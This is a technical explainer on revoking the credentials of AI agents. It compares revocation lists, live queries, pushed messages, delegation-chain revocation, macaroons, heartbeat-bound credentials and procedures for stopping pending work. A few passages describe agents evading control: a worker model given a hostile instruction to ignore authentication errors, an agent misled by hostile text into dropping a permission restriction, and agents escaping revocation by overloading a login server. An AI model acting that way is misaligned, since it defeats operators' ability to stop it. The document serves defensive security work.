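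Let's Encrypt had supported revocation lists since 2022. heise online's *Schedule published* reports that the CA/Browser Forum had already made OCSP optional for issuers and lists compulsory. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in its certificates on 7 May 2025 and switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August. Aas (2024), in *Intent to End OCSP Service*, expected the change not to affect websites or their visitors, but warned that it might affect some non-browser software. Gateways are in that category, so an operator whose gateway checks website certificates should find out whether it still relies on OCSP, and whether it accepts or refuses a certificate when an OCSP request gets no answer.

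These problems are smaller inside one company. The 1,000 agents would generate about 167 queries a second, roughly a thousandth of the load on Let's Encrypt, and the company is entitled to know what its own agents do. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases, because revoking a token that verifiers check entirely offline is extremely hard or impossible. The dependence on the login server is a more serious drawback than the delay.

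### Sending the revocation out

The issuer can instead send a message when it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework, a set of specifications from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one organisation sends security messages to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, or CAEP, defines messages for the framework, such as a notice that a login session is no longer valid. For an agent, the process would be:

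1. The gateway's operator registers with the issuer and chooses which agents and events to hear about.
2. When the issuer revokes a credential, it signs a message that identifies the agent and gives the event and time.
3. The issuer sends the message to every registered gateway, or holds it until the gateway next asks for messages.
4. The gateway checks the signature, confirms receipt, discards any stored decision about that agent and refuses its next call.

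Confirming receipt of a revocation doesn't show that the gateway has begun to refuse the agent, the problem named in the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). Messages can also fail to arrive, and a gateway that receives none can't distinguish a broken connection from a period without revocations. The framework lets a receiver request a test message. If the gateway requests one every five minutes and gets no reply, it should no longer treat its information as complete.

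Microsoft uses pushed messages in Continuous Access Evaluation, a feature of its login system. Services such as its email servers receive messages about certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account, and then refuse the account's existing tokens. Microsoft's documentation has given a delay of up to 15 minutes before a message takes effect. Because these services no longer depend on quick expiry, Microsoft can issue them longer-lived tokens. The documentation has given a lifetime of up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary tokens. The longer lifetime also lets people keep working through an outage of the login server.

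If the invoice agent had a 28-hour token and its gateway received such messages, the agent could make at most 150 calls after a revocation, compared with 600 under its present one-hour token. But if the message never arrived, the agent could make 16,800. On these worst-case figures, the longer token is better only if fewer than about one message in 37 is lost. A company could get most of the benefit with less risk by sending messages and keeping the one-hour token.

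The table compares the methods for the company with 1,000 agents, assuming that its gateways download a list every five minutes.

| Method | Delay | Traffic per day | What the issuer learns | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list or status list | Publication interval plus storage times | 11,520 downloads | Which gateways download the list | The gateway can use its last copy |
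| Query at each call | One round trip | 14.4 million queries | Every use of every credential | The gateway has no answer |
| Pushed message | Seconds to minutes | 80 messages, plus tests | Which gateways want to hear about which agents | The gateway goes on accepting the agent, unless a missing test message alerts it |

### How the delays add up

A revocation often passes through several systems, each of which adds a delay. On day 36 the tester withdraws the invoice agent's attestation. Suppose the tester publishes a status list every hour, and a caching server, which holds copies of files to reduce traffic, keeps each list for 10 minutes. The login server downloads the list every 30 minutes and stops issuing tokens once the list shows the revocation. The gateway accepts the agent's last token until two minutes after it expires, because the gateway's clock is two minutes slow.

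| Source of delay | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next list | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Old copy on the caching server | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Old copy on the login server | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Remaining life of the last token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Slow clock at the gateway | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 162 minutes | 82 minutes |

The revocation lag can therefore reach 162 minutes, long enough for 1,620 calls, although nothing in the system takes longer than an hour. If the tester published every five minutes, the maximum would fall to 107 minutes. Ten-minute tokens would then reduce it to 57 minutes, and having the login server download the list every five minutes as well would reduce it to 32. Correcting the clock would save two minutes, but a clock an hour slow would undo most of the improvement. Some operators set their gateways to accept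 tokens for a few minutes after expiry to allow for clock errors, which has the same effect as a slow clock.

The table assumes that every download succeeds. If somebody blocks downloads of the list, the login server could keep using an old copy for weeks. The server needs a limit on the list's age, and it should measure that age from when the tester signed the list, because measuring from the download would leave out the time the file spent on the caching server.

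In normal operation, the list can be up to 100 minutes old before the login server replaces it. A one-hour limit on the list's age would stop healthy agents on most days. A two-hour limit leaves 20 minutes to repair a fault and caps the total lag at 182 minutes, even if an attacker blocks every download. To set a tighter limit, the company first has to get the tester to publish more often.

### When the verifier gets no answer

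When a verifier's revocation list is too old or its query gets no reply, the verifier has to either accept the credential (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). Web browsers mostly failed open, because otherwise a fault in one issuer's server would have cut people off from thousands of websites.

But this made the check useless against the attackers who mattered most, because a criminal who can divert a victim's connection to a false site can usually block the browser's query to the issuer too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared the check to a seat belt that snaps when you crash.

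*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) studied the period around Heartbleed and found that issuers had revoked about 8% of unexpired certificates. In tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, desktop browsers often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, and mobile browsers never did. Chrome relied on a short list of important revocations that Google compiled, which covered only 0.35% of all revocations. Many browsers would therefore still have accepted certificates that website owners had revoked after Heartbleed.

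Engineers tried to make failing closed practical with stapling. The website fetches a recent signed OCSP answer about its own certificate and presents both together, so the browser doesn't need to contact the issuer. A website's owner could also ask for a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which browsers are meant to refuse if the answer is missing, so that an attacker gains nothing by blocking queries.

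This worked only if issuers, web servers and browsers all supported it. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, found that issuers' servers were still not fully reliable, and that most major browsers and web server programs did not fully support the marking. Few website owners used it. Let's Encrypt reported in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that only "a very small percentage" of its customers asked for the marking, and it has refused all such requests since 7 May 2025.

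A slow revocation server can cause more trouble than one that is down. In November 2020 Apple's OCSP server became overloaded, and programs took a long time to open on Macs. The Macs would have skipped the check if they couldn't reach the server, but they could, so they waited. In *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, Helme cites the trouble OCSP caused Mac users as one reason it should have ended sooner, and calls revocation checking on the web "pointless". That is too harsh for revocation in general, since CRLite now gives Firefox a check that an attacker can't defeat by blocking one query. To avoid such delays, a gateway should set a short time limit on each query and treat a late answer as a missing one.

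A criminal who controls somebody's Wi-Fi can block revocation checks, but an agent usually can't, because the gateway reaches the login server over the company's own network. An agent might still overload the login server with requests, and a group of compromised agents could do so more easily. If the gateway fails open, accepting credentials it can't check, an agent could escape revocation by causing an outage.

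The invoice company can estimate the cost of each policy. Suppose the tester's status list is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the login server fails closed during those hours, the company loses about $730 a year, because each day the agent is idle costs $2,000.

If the login server fails open and outages are accidental, a revoked agent gets through for 0.1% of the time left on its attestation. With 54 days left, that is 78 minutes, and at $7,200 a day the loss is about $390. The agent goes wrong once every four years, so the average loss is less than $100 a year. Failing open therefore looks cheaper.

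This result changes if an attacker can keep the list unavailable, because the revoked agent could then work for the full 54 days and cost the company about $389,000. Failing closed becomes cheaper if such an attack follows more than about one in 150 revocations. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a record of ordinary outages is a poor basis for the decision.

The company can combine policies. When a download fails, it can raise an alarm, keep using its last good list for up to two hours, and then refuse new tokens. This tolerates most faults and limits what an attacker can gain by causing one. A verifier with no connection probably has to depend on expiry dates, as Krul and Ruj point out.

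### Who should set the freshness limit

The company's two-hour limit depends on how often the tester publishes. Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, argued that the party accepting a credential, not the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the accepting party bears the risk if the credential is no longer good. An issuer that publishes an hourly list in effect decides for everyone. A bank that wants evidence less than 10 minutes old can't get it, and hourly updates don't help a library that would accept last week's evidence.

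Rivest also argued that the holder should supply the evidence that a credential is still valid. If the bank wants proof issued in the last 10 minutes, the agent has to obtain it from the issuer and present it with the payment. The simplest proof is a newly issued credential. Stapling and short-lived access tokens use the same idea. This approach suits agents well because an agent can fetch a new proof in a fraction of a second, and the issuer doesn't have to know in advance which banks the agent will deal with.

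McDaniel and Rubin (2000) argued in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"* that several of Rivest's objections to certificate revocation lists depended on assumptions about where people would use them. They compared three settings and found that lists were the most efficient method in some of them. They also described revocation on demand, a way to get timely information from lists.

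McDaniel and Rubin's reply does not refute Rivest's main principle. A verifier can set its own limit on how old revocation information may be and still use a list, if the issuer publishes often enough to meet that limit. Firefox's small updates support their argument about efficiency, because downloading 27 kilobytes every six hours uses far less traffic than a separate query for each website. But six hours would be much too long for a bank deciding whether to accept an agent's payment.

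Blackburn and colleagues apply a similar principle to individual payments. In their proposal, the greatest acceptable age of a status record is the smaller of two limits, one for the payment's level of risk and one from the organisation's general policy:

age of status record ≤ min(risk limit, policy limit)

For a small, reversible payment to a known supplier, the verifier may use a stored status record up to the longest age limit. An ordinary supplier payment has a shorter limit, and the verifier asks for a live answer if the evidence has changed or the record is close to its limit. A large or irreversible payment, or one to a new or changed account, always needs a live answer. If the verifier can't get one, the system holds, reviews or refuses the payment according to the risk. The system also logs which status record it used and how old that record was, so an auditor can check the decision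 later.

The proposal gives no figures for the limits and reports no tests. In its main example, the paying company also configures the rules. Rivest's argument implies that a bank should add its own limit if it would have to refund a fraudulent payment.

Even a live check of the credential's status would not stop the invoice agent's first payment to the false account, because nobody would have revoked the credential yet. Another part of the proposal, which requires a person to approve a payment to a changed account, could stop it.

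### Agents without a common issuer

These methods assume that the verifier can find the issuer and that the issuer knows where to send any pushed messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations follow shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

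On the open internet, no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, so nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems rely on quick expiry instead, which Reid and colleagues say doesn't work well for long-running agents. Automatic renewal in the background can solve much of that problem, but only if the agent has an issuer that is willing to renew its credential and can also refuse to do so.

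Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but they have no incentive to issue them to agents that people run on their own machines, so many agents have none. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no single organisation with the authority and funding to create one. The technical standards already exist, so they see this mainly as a problem of getting organisations to cooperate. In the meantime, they suggest that companies agree to share incident reports. This would help the companies that take part, but the reports wouldn't reach verifiers that nobody knew about.

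In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose NANDA, an index in which software could look up agents from many organisations. The index would hold only a short record for each agent, with its identifier and the address of a longer document. That document would contain signed claims about what the agent can do and who has audited it. The issuers of those claims would publish revocation lists, which other agents would check when they dealt with the agent.

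Raskar and colleagues advise verifiers to store results for less time than the shortest lifetime of any credential involved. This is sensible but not quite strict enough, because a stored decision can still outlast the credential. Suppose a credential lasts five minutes and a gateway stores its decision for four. If the gateway checks the credential just before it expires, the decision remains in use for almost four more minutes, so an agent could keep access for nearly nine minutes after a revocation. To keep the maximum at five, the gateway should also discard the decision as soon as the credential expires. For high-risk agents, such as those in finance or healthcare, Raskar and colleagues recommend checking with more than one source.

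The paper also says that its design allows revocation in less than a second, partly because credentials last less than five minutes. But a five-minute credential can keep working for up to five minutes after the issuer revokes it, unless the verifier checks its status. The paper's example index record can be stored for an hour, and the certification in its sample document lasts a year. An hour is harmless if the verifier uses the record only to find the document and then checks the claims afresh, but it is too long if removing an agent from the index is supposed to stop it. Removal also wouldn't interrupt two agents that have already connected, because they don't need the index again until their session expires. The figure of less than a second is a design goal, since the paper reports no measurements of revocation and leaves the detailed procedures to future work.

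A bank can still protect itself from an unfamiliar agent by refusing it unless it presents a recent signed proof from an issuer the bank already trusts. This will exclude many honest agents, so the bank may decide to let agents without this proof read public information but not move money.

### Matching the method to the action

The same agent can need different methods for different actions. A gateway that handles each call can look up the action and apply its limit, even though the agent presents the same token every time. The limits below are examples for the invoice agent, and the company should adjust them to its own losses.

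| Risk | Example | How the gateway learns of a revocation | Oldest acceptable status | If there is no current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading an invoice | Token expiry or a downloaded list | 2 hours | Refuse the call |
| Medium | Paying a known supplier a usual amount | Pushed messages, with a list every 5 minutes as a backup | 10 minutes | Hold the payment and try again |
| High | Paying a new or changed account, or an unusually large amount | A query to the issuer just before the payment | No stored answer | Refuse, and alert a person |

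## Revoking agents that have passed authority to others

Revoking the invoice agent's token may not stop the task, even if the gateway learns of the revocation at once, because agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own credential. A delegation chain is the sequence in which a person passes authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on. To stop the whole task, the company has to end every credential in the chain and deal with any work the agents have already sent to other systems.

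### How a sub-agent gets its credential

Suppose the invoice agent hands the job of reading invoices to a sub-agent. The invoice agent sends its token to the login server and asks for another that allows only reading. If it shared its own token instead, the sub-agent could also start payments, and the gateway's log would not show which agent had made a call. The server checks that the request stays within the original permissions and signs a new token, which can also record the delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes an "actor" field that identifies the agent with delegated authority.

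The gateway checks the sub-agent's token by its signature and expiry date, and neither changes when the issuer revokes the invoice agent's token. If the login server recorded which token came from which, it can revoke them together. But if the sub-agent belongs to another company and uses a token from that company's server, the invoice agent's company may not know that the token exists.

Longer chains are harder to trace. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, finds that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what three or four steps down a chain. Proposals to fix this have not reached production. The OpenID Foundation's white paper concludes that existing methods work for one agent using several tools inside one organisation, but that the problems of agents working across the open web remain "largely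 unsolved". Those problems include identity, permissions and accountability along delegation chains as well as revocation, which depends on the other three because an issuer can't revoke a credential that it can't trace. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that platforms without shared standards build incompatible procedures for delegating and revoking authority.

The white paper advises companies to delete a compromised agent's identity as well as revoke its current credentials. It suggests deleting the identity through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, so that every connected service removes the agent. The extension of SCIM to agents is still experimental. A sub-agent with its own identity would have to be deleted separately.

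### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

An agent that starts dozens of sub-agents may not want to ask the login server for each token. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The restrictions are called caveats, and the method relies on HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

1. The service creates a random identifier and computes a signature from it, using a secret key K. It gives both to the agent.
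2. To restrict the token, the agent writes a caveat, such as "reading only", and computes a new signature from it, using the old signature as the key.
3. The agent gives its sub-agent the identifier, the caveat and the new signature, but keeps the old signature to itself.
4. When the sub-agent makes a call, the service recomputes the signatures from K, compares the last one with the token, and checks that every caveat holds.

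In symbols, with two caveats:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

A sub-agent that holds s₁ can add another caveat and pass the token on. It can't remove the first caveat, because that would require s₀, which nobody knows a practical way to recover from s₁. Permissions therefore never grow along the chain, but they may still be too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model may be choosing the permissions to pass on. If the invoice agent is misled by hostile text, it may leave out a caveat it should have added.

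Macaroons make it easy to revoke a whole chain. Every token derived from the original contains the same identifier, so the service can refuse them all by refusing that identifier. Stopping just one sub-agent is harder, because its parent made the token without contacting the service, which may never have received it. To make this possible, the parent can add a caveat in advance that requires recent proof from a revocation-checking service. If the checking service stops issuing proofs to the sub-agent, only the sub-agent's token and any derived from it stop working, once the proofs already issued expire.

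Only a service that knows the secret key can check an ordinary macaroon. Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead, so any gateway with the issuer's public key can check a token. Each restriction a holder adds to a Biscuit token has its own revocation identifier, which a gateway can use to refuse one sub-agent's token and any tokens derived from it. Someone still has to record the identifier and send it to the gateway.

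### A child credential must not outlive its parent

Whichever kind of token an agent passes on, it should expire no later than the agent's own. Macaroons follow this rule automatically. If several caveats set a time limit, all of them must hold, so the earliest one decides. With separately signed tokens, the issuer has to enforce the rule. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, an individual proposal for a standard, sets the expiry as follows:

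child's expiry = min(requested expiry, parent's expiry)

This rule ensures that every token in a chain of delegations expires no later than the original. Yakung's draft allows up to ten delegations in a row. Without the rule, if the original token lasted an hour and each agent issued another one-hour token just before its own expired, the last token would outlive the original by nearly ten hours.

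Yakung also writes, wrongly, that the rule makes revoking a parent token effectively expire all its descendants, even if no one looks up revocations. Suppose the parent's token lasts from 9:00 to 10:00 and the child's from 9:05 to 9:50. If the issuer revokes the parent's token at 9:10, the child's token still has 40 minutes left, and a gateway that checks only the signature and date will accept it. In the draft, each token also lists the identifiers of all its ancestors, so the issuer can find and revoke every descendant of a revoked token. This closes the gap only at gateways that check the issuer's revocation records or a recent copy of them.

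The rule also has to cover renewal. If the sub-agent can renew its token without any check on the invoice agent, it can keep its access indefinitely after the invoice agent has lost its own. At each renewal, the login server should check that no agent higher up the chain has been revoked or suspended, and that their attestations have not expired. Limits on use need similar care. If an agent with a 50-call credential could give 50 calls to each of ten sub-agents, those sub-agents could make 500 calls in total.

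*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, requires verifiers to check the whole delegation chain and forbids agents from passing on more permissions than they have. It recommends time limits on delegation but doesn't require them, so a company that adopts it should make them compulsory.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Revoking a whole chain in this way still requires a list or message to reach every gateway. In a scheme from Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, sub-agents instead lose access automatically when their parent stops. The paper is a preprint, and Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security company. While the parent is running, it signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. With an interval of 10 seconds, the scheme works as follows:

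1. The parent creates a credential for each sub-agent. The credential includes a hash that links it to the key with which the parent signs heartbeats.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current interval and sends this heartbeat to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent makes a call, the gateway sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
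4. The gateway checks both signatures and the link to the parent's key, then uses its own clock to work out how old the heartbeat is. If it is more than three intervals old, the gateway refuses the call.

The gateway needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents soon lose access, without anyone having to send a revocation.

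The longest time that a sub-agent can keep access follows from the way the gateway counts. Suppose the parent signs heartbeat 100 at 1,000 seconds and the operator shuts it down immediately afterwards. The gateway accepts that heartbeat during intervals 100 to 103, and refuses it when interval 104 begins, at 1,040 seconds. The sub-agent has kept its access for 40 seconds, which is the 30-second freshness limit plus one 10-second interval. If the gateway's clock is a second slow, it keeps it for 41:

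longest access = freshness limit + interval + clock error = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds

If the operator shuts the parent down just before it would have signed the next heartbeat, access lasts only about 30 seconds.

Deochake measured a maximum of 39.2 seconds with these settings, excluding clock error. With a two-second interval, the limit was 8 seconds and the measured maximum was 7.8. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, which is over the limit, but Deochake counts it as a pass. He does not explain the excess, which may only reflect how the test measured time.

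In a more realistic trial, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept making tool calls after Deochake shut down the program that coordinated them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for nearly an hour. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls in a full hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20 seconds that the trial's settings allowed. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference came entirely from how long their access lasted.

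Deochake also gave a worker a hostile instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The worker kept trying after the shutdown, but the heartbeat check blocked all 10 of its attempts. When only filters on the model's prompts and outputs were in place, the worker made 20 successful calls. The heartbeat check worked better because it did not rely on the model following instructions.

### How much heartbeats shorten the exposure

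Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement, which comes from dividing a one-hour token lifetime by 40 seconds. Against five-minute tokens, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A gateway that checked every call with the issuer could refuse the sub-agents sooner than heartbeats would. Heartbeats help most when the gateway can't reach the issuer, as long as the heartbeats can still reach the sub-agents.

They also do nothing until somebody notices a problem and shuts down the parent, as Deochake acknowledges. A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running, so the invoice agent would keep signing heartbeats, and all its sub-agents would keep working, during the 16 days before anyone stops it. The company could instead have a separate server sign each heartbeat after checking that nobody has suspended the parent.

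An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats after the shutdown. The company then has to tell every gateway to stop trusting that key, which brings back the problem of getting a revocation to every gateway. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware so that nobody can copy it. But an attacker who controls the parent's software may still be able to use it to get signatures from the hardware until the operator shuts that software down.

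The token's own expiry time creates another risk. Deochake suggests setting it to about 24 hours, since the heartbeat will normally end access much sooner. But software that checks ordinary access tokens usually ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so a gateway that hasn't been updated would ignore the heartbeat and accept the token for the full 24 hours. That would leave the company worse off than it is now with one-hour tokens. The company should keep the one-hour expiry at least until it has confirmed that every gateway checks heartbeats.

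The checking procedure in the paper verifies one heartbeat, from the sub-agent's immediate parent. This isn't enough for a longer chain, because if the operator shuts down the agent at the top, a coordinator below it could go on signing heartbeats for its own workers. The gateway therefore has to check a heartbeat from every agent above the sub-agent. Deochake notes elsewhere in the paper that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the chain. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, shutting down the top agent ended access for the other 48 within 16 seconds.

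Lost heartbeats can also stop honest agents. If none get through for 40 seconds, every sub-agent loses access, even if nothing is wrong with the parent. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, gateways refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. But after a shutdown, the sub-agents could use the stored heartbeats as they came due, which would extend the 41 seconds by up to 30.

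Deochake proposes that a parent revoke a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. This can fail because all of a parent's children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded sub-agent can get a copy from another child. One of the paper's delivery methods even has agents forward heartbeats to each other. To exclude one sub-agent reliably, the parent would have to sign a separate heartbeat for each child.

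### Revoking one link in a network

Delegation often forms a network, because several agents may use the same specialist. Suppose the company authorises a purchasing agent, A, and a payments agent, B. Both delegate to C, which checks suppliers' bank details, and C delegates to D, which reads documents. The company decides that A should no longer use C. If the company revokes C and everything below C, B can't get its suppliers checked either.

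Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint, propose revoking the link between two agents instead of either agent's credential. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations connects it to the company. The agents that should lose authority are those that the company could reach before it removed the link but can't reach afterwards:

agents to cut off = reachable(all links) − reachable(remaining links)

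| Links removed | Agents that lose authority | Agents cut off if everything below the link goes |
|---|---|---|
| Company to A | A | A, C, D |
| A to C | None | C, D |
| B to C | None | C, D |
| C to D | D | D |
| A to C and B to C | C, D | C, D |

The last row shows why an issuer has to consider simultaneous revocations together. Removing only one of the two links to C cuts off no agents, so software that checked each removal separately and combined the results would leave C and D running. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches they tried in random networks. Software can avoid the error by removing all the links before it works out which agents are still connected.

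The opposite mistake can happen between companies. If D belongs to another company and has authority only through C, it should lose that authority when C does. But the first company's records may end at C, so its revocation never reaches D. Liu and colleagues deal with this by having companies sign every link. The company that runs an agent also signs a complete list of the links into it, so a verifier can check, without a central server, who should lose authority. Their design does not cover how a revocation reaches the verifier.

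To see how often such cases arise, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several sources of authority. They then selected 320 cases in which a shared agent lost one link but had another. Their method kept the agent working in every case, while revoking everything below the lost link always cut it off. This confirms that the software follows their rule, but it doesn't show how common shared agents are in practice, because the researchers designed the workflows. They also surveyed 28 applications by other developers and found 47 networks, 31 of which contained an agent with several parents. However, these networks were maps of how work could flow, not records of delegated authority.

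The rule suits cases where either parent's approval is enough. If company policy requires both A and B to approve C's work, removing either link should stop C. The company also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If only A gave C the right to edit suppliers' records, C should lose that right when the company removes the link from A, but keep the reading rights it got from B.

Before removing a link, the company should consider why it wants to. If C's own behaviour has changed, the company should revoke C's credentials, however many agents still rely on it. If somebody has compromised A, the company should remove A's authority, but that may not be enough, because A may already have sent C false bank details that C would go on using in its work for B. Although C's authority is still valid, the company should suspend it until someone has checked C's memory.

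### Work that continues after revocation

Work that agents have started can continue even after every agent in the chain has lost access. Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent tells the bank to pay a supplier on Friday. The bank checks the token on Monday and puts the payment in a queue. If the issuer revokes the token on Wednesday, the payment still goes out on Friday, because the bank has no reason to check the token again. An agent may also leave behind a hotel reservation, a job that runs every night, or a message that another system has not yet read.

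The exposure window ends when the last verifier refuses the credential, so it doesn't include this harm. If the invoice agent schedules every payment five days ahead and makes about 14 wrong payments a day, about 72 will be waiting at the bank when the company revokes its credentials. At $500 each, they would cost $36,000. Cutting the revocation lag from an hour to 40 seconds would save only about $300, so a company in this position should call the bank to stop the pending payments before it works on faster revocation.

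Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint, describe a procedure for establishing that no such work remains. Both work for a company called Accentrust and have university affiliations. They point out that an operator can cancel a task, revoke its token and see its program exit, and yet a queued message can still complete a reservation. Their procedure has five steps:

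1. **Retire the authority.** The issuer gives each grant of authority a version number. To stop the work, it retires the current version, so that no agent can use it to create new credentials or delegations. It also fixes the list of services that might hold old work, and of messages already sent between them.
2. **Block old work at each provider.** Every service on the list, such as the bank, installs a block at the last point where it can still refuse an action. It then refuses any action that relies on the retired version.
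3. **Account for what got through.** Some old work may go ahead before a provider installs its block. The provider has to issue a receipt for each such action. All other work has to end, or move to another source of authority that is still valid.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique number, and the procedure matches every message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
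5. **Report the result.** The result is "closed" if the evidence is complete, "not closed" if some old work is still live, and "unknown" if evidence is missing or contradictory.

The fourth step is necessary because two providers can both correctly report empty queues while a message is still travelling between them, so the work isn't over. The third step protects shared agents in much the same way as Liu and colleagues' rule. If C is checking a supplier for A, and B independently authorises the same check, the system can record B as the new source of authority and let the work continue. It has to make that change explicitly, because a link from B doesn't by itself show that B authorised this particular check.

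Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases, using their own software on one computer. A separate program simulated an agent that had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the case tested | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task only | 2 | The late action went ahead |
| Retiring the authority without a block | 1 | The late action went ahead; not closed |
| Retiring the authority and installing a block | 2 | The block stopped the action; closed |
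| The same, after a restart or with a program using old data | 2 | The block stopped the action; closed |
| Moving work to another valid authority | 1 | The work continued; closed |
| Actions that went through before the block | 1 | Both had receipts; closed |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Not closed |
| A provider without evidence or without a block | 2 | Unknown |
| Repeated requests for the final certificate | 1 | An exact repeat got the same certificate; altered requests failed |
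| Incomplete authority, an unregistered message, or an attempt to reopen a finished one | 3 | The software rejected each |

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A second, separately written program confirmed every result and rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified. The most useful comparison is between the cases with and without a block. In both, the agent had scheduled the same action and the issuer had retired the agent's authority, but the action went ahead only in the case without a block. The tests used no real bank, queue or cloud service, so they show that the software follows the design, but not that real providers could or would take part.

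To take part, a provider would have to list the old work it holds, refuse that work at the last moment and sign records of what it did. Many outside services will offer only a way to cancel. In MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, a cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out, and it doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

If a provider offers no evidence, Zhu and Wang's procedure reports "unknown", and waiting longer doesn't change that. They show that no method could do better by observing only from outside, because a provider with nothing left to do may look exactly the same as one with a payment still in its queue. The guarantee covers only the services on the list. If an agent has sent work to an unregistered service, the procedure could report "closed" while that work continues.

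"Closed" doesn't mean anyone has reversed the harm. The company still has to separately recover payments that went through before the block, and the receipts list which ones to pursue.

A company can avoid some of this work by keeping delayed payments as instructions in its own queue and having the agent get a token for each one only on the day it is due. After a revocation, the company can then find and stop every pending payment without the bank's help. If a provider insists on holding delayed payments itself, the company should ask for a way to list and cancel them, and should do so before letting an agent use the service. If the provider can't offer either, the company can limit how far ahead the agent may schedule payments and how much money may be pending at any time.

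## Testing whether a revocation took effect

A gateway can still accept an agent's credential after the issuer has correctly reported revoking it. The company can check whether this is happening by trying the credential again after the revocation. It can only test credentials it knows about, so it first needs a list of all the agent's credentials.

### Listing what the agent holds

Deleting an agent from the dashboard that runs it may leave its keys and accounts in other services active, because nobody has told those services about the deletion. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from a seller of compliance software, gives the example of an agent that shares a token with two other automated programs. When the company retires the agent, nobody can say which of the token's permissions belong to it, and revoking the token might break the other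 two programs. The company can avoid breaking them by giving each its own token, then revoking the shared one once the logs show that neither program still uses it.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, calls this problem improper offboarding and ranks it first among ten risks to "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that programs use. Contributors later expanded the entry in a change published on GitHub as *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025). The expanded entry rates the weakness as widespread, easy to exploit and hard to detect, and describes three ways it can arise. A company may shut down a service but leave its accounts active. The owner of an account may leave without anyone taking it over. Or a developer who has seen a key may leave, and nobody replaces the key. Closing the developer's own login doesn't help then, because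 the key works without it.

*Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) says its contributors ranked the risks using breach data, industry reports and their own experience. They came from security companies such as Snyk and Orca, so the ranking is an informed opinion from people with a commercial interest. The evidence that old keys often keep working is firmer. According to Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, GitGuardian, a company that looks for keys and passwords exposed in public code, found that 64% of those exposed as far back as 2022 were still valid in early 2026.

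For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

| What the agent holds | Where to look | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity certificate | Issuer's records | Revoke it |
| Access tokens | Login server | Revoke them and block renewal |
| API keys | Password stores, source code, each outside service | Delete each key at the service that issued it |
| Login sessions | Each service's list of active sessions | End each session separately |
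| Shared accounts and tokens | Gateway logs that show several programs using one credential | Move the other programs to new credentials, then revoke |
| Sub-agents' credentials | Delegation records | Revoke the whole chain |

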